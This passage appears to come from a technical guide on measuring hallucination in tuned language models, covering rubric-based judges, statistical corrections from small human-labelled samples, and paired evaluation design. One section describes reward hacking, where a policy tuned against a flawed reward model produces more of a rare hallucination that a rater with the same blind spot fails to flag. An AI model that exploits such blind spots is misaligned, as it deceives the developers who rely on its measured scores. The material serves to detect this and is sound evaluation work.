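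The same leaderboard does report the two problems separately in its test of questions about images. For each question, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked the essential ones. Each answer gets one verdict on whether it includes the essential facts and another on whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and covered the essential facts in 59.9%, compared with 57.3% and 68.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Their combined scores, 44.1% and 46.1%, don't show this difference.

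Cheng and colleagues checked both of the rater's verdicts against human annotations. The rater caught 78.3% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 17.7% of the cases without one. It was worse at recognising complete answers, accepting only 64.2% of those that people judged to cover enough essential facts. An automatic measure of lost content therefore needs human validation as much as a measure of hallucination does.

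### Rubrics for single questions

A rubric written for one question can list the acceptable and unacceptable answers, while a general prompt has to explain hallucination for every possible question. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that answer questions about audio clips. Many of its 12,000 questions contain a false premise, for example by asking about the cat's meows in a recording of a doorbell. The model can avoid hallucinating by correcting the premise or by saying it can't tell.

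A language model drafted a rubric for each question, describing what would make an answer hallucinated or grounded. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, then judged the answers using the rubric and a text description of the audio. Seven researchers labelled 1,000 answers by hand. Where the judge's verdicts differed from the researchers' labels, Soi and colleagues revised the instructions for writing rubrics and regenerated the rubrics. For example, if a question asks about violin technique in a piano recording, a rubric that requires the model to correct the question's mistake would wrongly fail an answer that says it can't identify any violin technique.

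Rubrics raised the judge's agreement with people more than any other added component, while web search made little difference. The final judge agreed with people on 90.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.797. People agreed with each other about 4 percentage points more often.

This estimate is probably somewhat too high. Soi and colleagues refined the rubrics and prompts on the same annotated answers they used to measure agreement, and took the judge's six worked examples from that set. The annotators could also see the rubric while they labelled, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the judge's. A new set of answers, labelled by people who had not seen the rubrics, would be a fairer test.

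The researchers also used their human labels to check two older audio benchmarks, which score answers for correctness. On both, the original scoring gave much higher hallucination rates than people did, partly because it counted admissions of uncertainty as hallucinations. Such scoring would not measure most of the benefit of training a model to say "I don't know".

The judge's remaining errors limit which improvements it can detect. Soi and colleagues tried four methods that change how a model picks its next token. For the model Qwen2.5-Omni, the most effective one lowered the hallucination rate from 36.1% to 35.7%. Since the judge disagreed with people on about one answer in ten, a small change in its errors could easily produce that difference. For another model, Kimi-Audio, one method lowered the rate from 50.5% to 32.8%, which is much harder to explain by judge error alone.

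### Raters that share the reward's errors

An error that both the reward model and the rater miss can become more common during tuning without affecting the measured rate. The previous section described a reward model that caught most of a policy's errors but gave a high score to a rare kind, which made up 2% of answers before tuning. The next table compares two raters on that example. Both flag 5% of clean answers. One catches 80% of all hallucinated answers, and the other catches 80% of the common kind but, like the reward model, none of the rare kind.

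| β | True hallucination rate | Measured by the independent rater | Measured by the rater with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 20% | 20.0% | 18.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| 0.05 | 13.1% | 14.8% | 4.3% |
| 0.02 | 69.2% | 56.9% | 1.5% |

Before tuning, the raters differ by less than 2 points, so comparing them on the untuned model's answers would hardly reveal the shared blind spot. At β = 0.02, more than two-thirds of answers contain a hallucination, but the rater with that blind spot flags very few.

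Complete overlap of this kind is unlikely in practice, but many experiments have some. Kang and colleagues used FActScore both to label training data and to measure the results. In some of Wen and colleagues' runs, the training and test judges came from the same model family.

A gain can be real even when the measures used for training and evaluation overlap. Tian and colleagues used FActScore for both, and the people they hired still found a large improvement. Human raters also found a large gain for Roit and colleagues, though it was smaller in relative terms than the gain the classifier measured.

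A rater from another developer, trained on different data, should share fewer errors with the reward. It could still share some, because language models learn from much of the same public text. The only direct check is to have people label answers that the policy produced after training with the reward.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a check of this kind, though on reasoning tasks rather than hallucination. Two of the researchers judged 100 answers, ten from each checkpoint between training steps 20 and 200, on the 664 rubric items that applied. They agreed with the model that supplied the reward on 89.3% of items, with a kappa of 0.76. Sampling throughout training can also show whether agreement falls as the policy's score rises, although ten answers per checkpoint would reveal only a large drop.

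### Using a few human labels to correct many verdicts

Human labels can correct a rater as well as validate it. Usually, people label a small random sample of the tuned model's answers, and the rater rates both this sample and a much larger set.

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the small sample to estimate c and f. Few of the labelled answers contain a hallucination, so the estimate of c, the catch rate, is imprecise. If people label 300 answers and the true hallucination rate is 10%, that estimate is based on about 30 answers, and a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

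Errors in f matter even more. Suppose the developer believes the rater flags 5% of clean answers when it really flags 7%. At a true hallucination rate of 10%, the corrected estimate is 12.4%. If the developer instead believes c is 80% when it is really 78%, the estimate is 9.7%. Errors in f have the larger effect because there are nine clean answers for every hallucinated one.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating c and f separately. It starts from the rater's average on the large set and adds the average difference between human and rater verdicts on the small one:

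estimate = (rater's rate on the large set) + (human rate − rater's rate on the small set)

When tuning only hides the errors, the automatic rater measures 14% hallucination on the large set. On the small set, people find about 20% and the rater about 14%, so the correction is 6 points and the corrected estimate is 20%. The method makes no assumption about the rater's errors, but the small set has to be a random sample of the same model's answers. If the labels come from the untuned model, on which people and the rater both found 20%, the correction is zero and the false gain remains. These labels would also give the wrong answer if hallucination really halved, because the estimate would stay at 12.5% instead of falling to 10%.

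How much the rater helps depends on how closely its verdicts follow the human ones. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula for a refined version of the method, PPI++. With a very large set of rated answers, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the human labels alone, where

ρ² = (c − f)² · θ(1 − θ) / ( m(1 − m) )

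is the squared correlation between human and rater verdicts. One can use it to calculate how many human labels would give the same precision without a rater:

| Situation | ρ² | 300 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning halves hallucination to 10%, rater catches 80% | 0.46 | about 560 |
| Rate stays at 20%, rater catches 50% | 0.27 | about 410 |
| Each of the original FACTS judges, on its test set | 0.17 to 0.19 | 360 to 370 |

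Thousands of free verdicts from the FACTS judges would therefore add about as much information as 60 or 70 more human labels. A better rater would add more, but none of these raters comes close to replacing human raters.

Shen and colleagues propose a method that makes more use of the rater's structure. It treats θ, c and f as unknown and looks for the values that make all the observed verdicts most likely. Write n₁₀ for the number of labelled answers that people called hallucinated and the rater called clean, and similarly for the other combinations. Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers that the rater flagged and passed in the large set. The method maximises

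n₁₁ log(θc) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − c)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + N₁ log m + N₀ log(1 − m)

With few labels, this can produce an implausible catch rate. The researchers therefore restrict c and f to ranges calculated from the labelled answers. For example, if the rater caught 16 of 20 hallucinated answers, their default setting would limit c to between roughly 67% and 87%. More labels narrow the range.

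The restriction makes the estimate steadier but biases it if the true value lies outside the range. In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe outputs, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that don't divide the data into groups, which is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version that groups answers by the rater's confidence and estimates c and f separately for each group lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. The experiments didn't test either version on hallucination, where a rater's errors may depend less predictably on its confidence.

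The method also assumes that both sets of answers come from the same model. It can therefore replace some of the human labels on the tuned model's answers, but it can't use labels on the untuned model's answers to do so. Comparing the two models requires a labelled sample from each.

### A test for a tuned model

A developer can measure the gain with a few hundred prompts that were not used in training or in choosing β. The untuned and tuned models both answer every prompt, with the same instructions and sampling settings. Using the same prompts for both models removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty.

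Suppose the untuned model hallucinates on 20% of prompts and the tuned model on 10%, including 6% on which both hallucinate. Then only the untuned model hallucinates on 14% of prompts, and only the tuned model on 4%. With 300 shared prompts, the measured gain would be 10 points, plus or minus 4.7. With a separate set of 300 prompts for each model, the margin would be 5.7 points. About 130 shared prompts would be enough to detect this gain four times out of five. To detect a fall from 20% to 15% as reliably, the developer would need about 500, if the models' hallucinations overlapped to a similar degree.

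The annotators should see the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. They should not see the rater's verdicts either, since a proposed label can influence their own. Two people should label each answer, and a third should resolve disagreements. Two labels for each of 600 answers would cost about $1,080 at the 90 cents per judgement that Chang and colleagues paid. Checking 600 biographies claim by claim would cost $2,400 at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid.

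The same annotators can measure lost content. Before anyone sees the answers, someone lists the points that a good answer to each prompt should include. The argument-rewriting task already supplies this list. The annotators then mark each point as correctly included, wrong, missing or acknowledged as unknown. For questions without a source, the list should come from a reference text, and the developer should also report how many questions each model declined and how many supported claims its answers contained.

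An automatic rater can then judge thousands more answers from both models, provided the prompts come from the same pool as the labelled ones. The developer calculates the correction separately for each model and compares the rater's two catch rates. If the rater caught 80% of the untuned model's hallucinations but only 50% of the tuned model's, at least part of the uncorrected fall in hallucinations is an artefact of the rater missing a larger share of them. The hallucinations it missed are the most useful answers to add to the reward model's training data.
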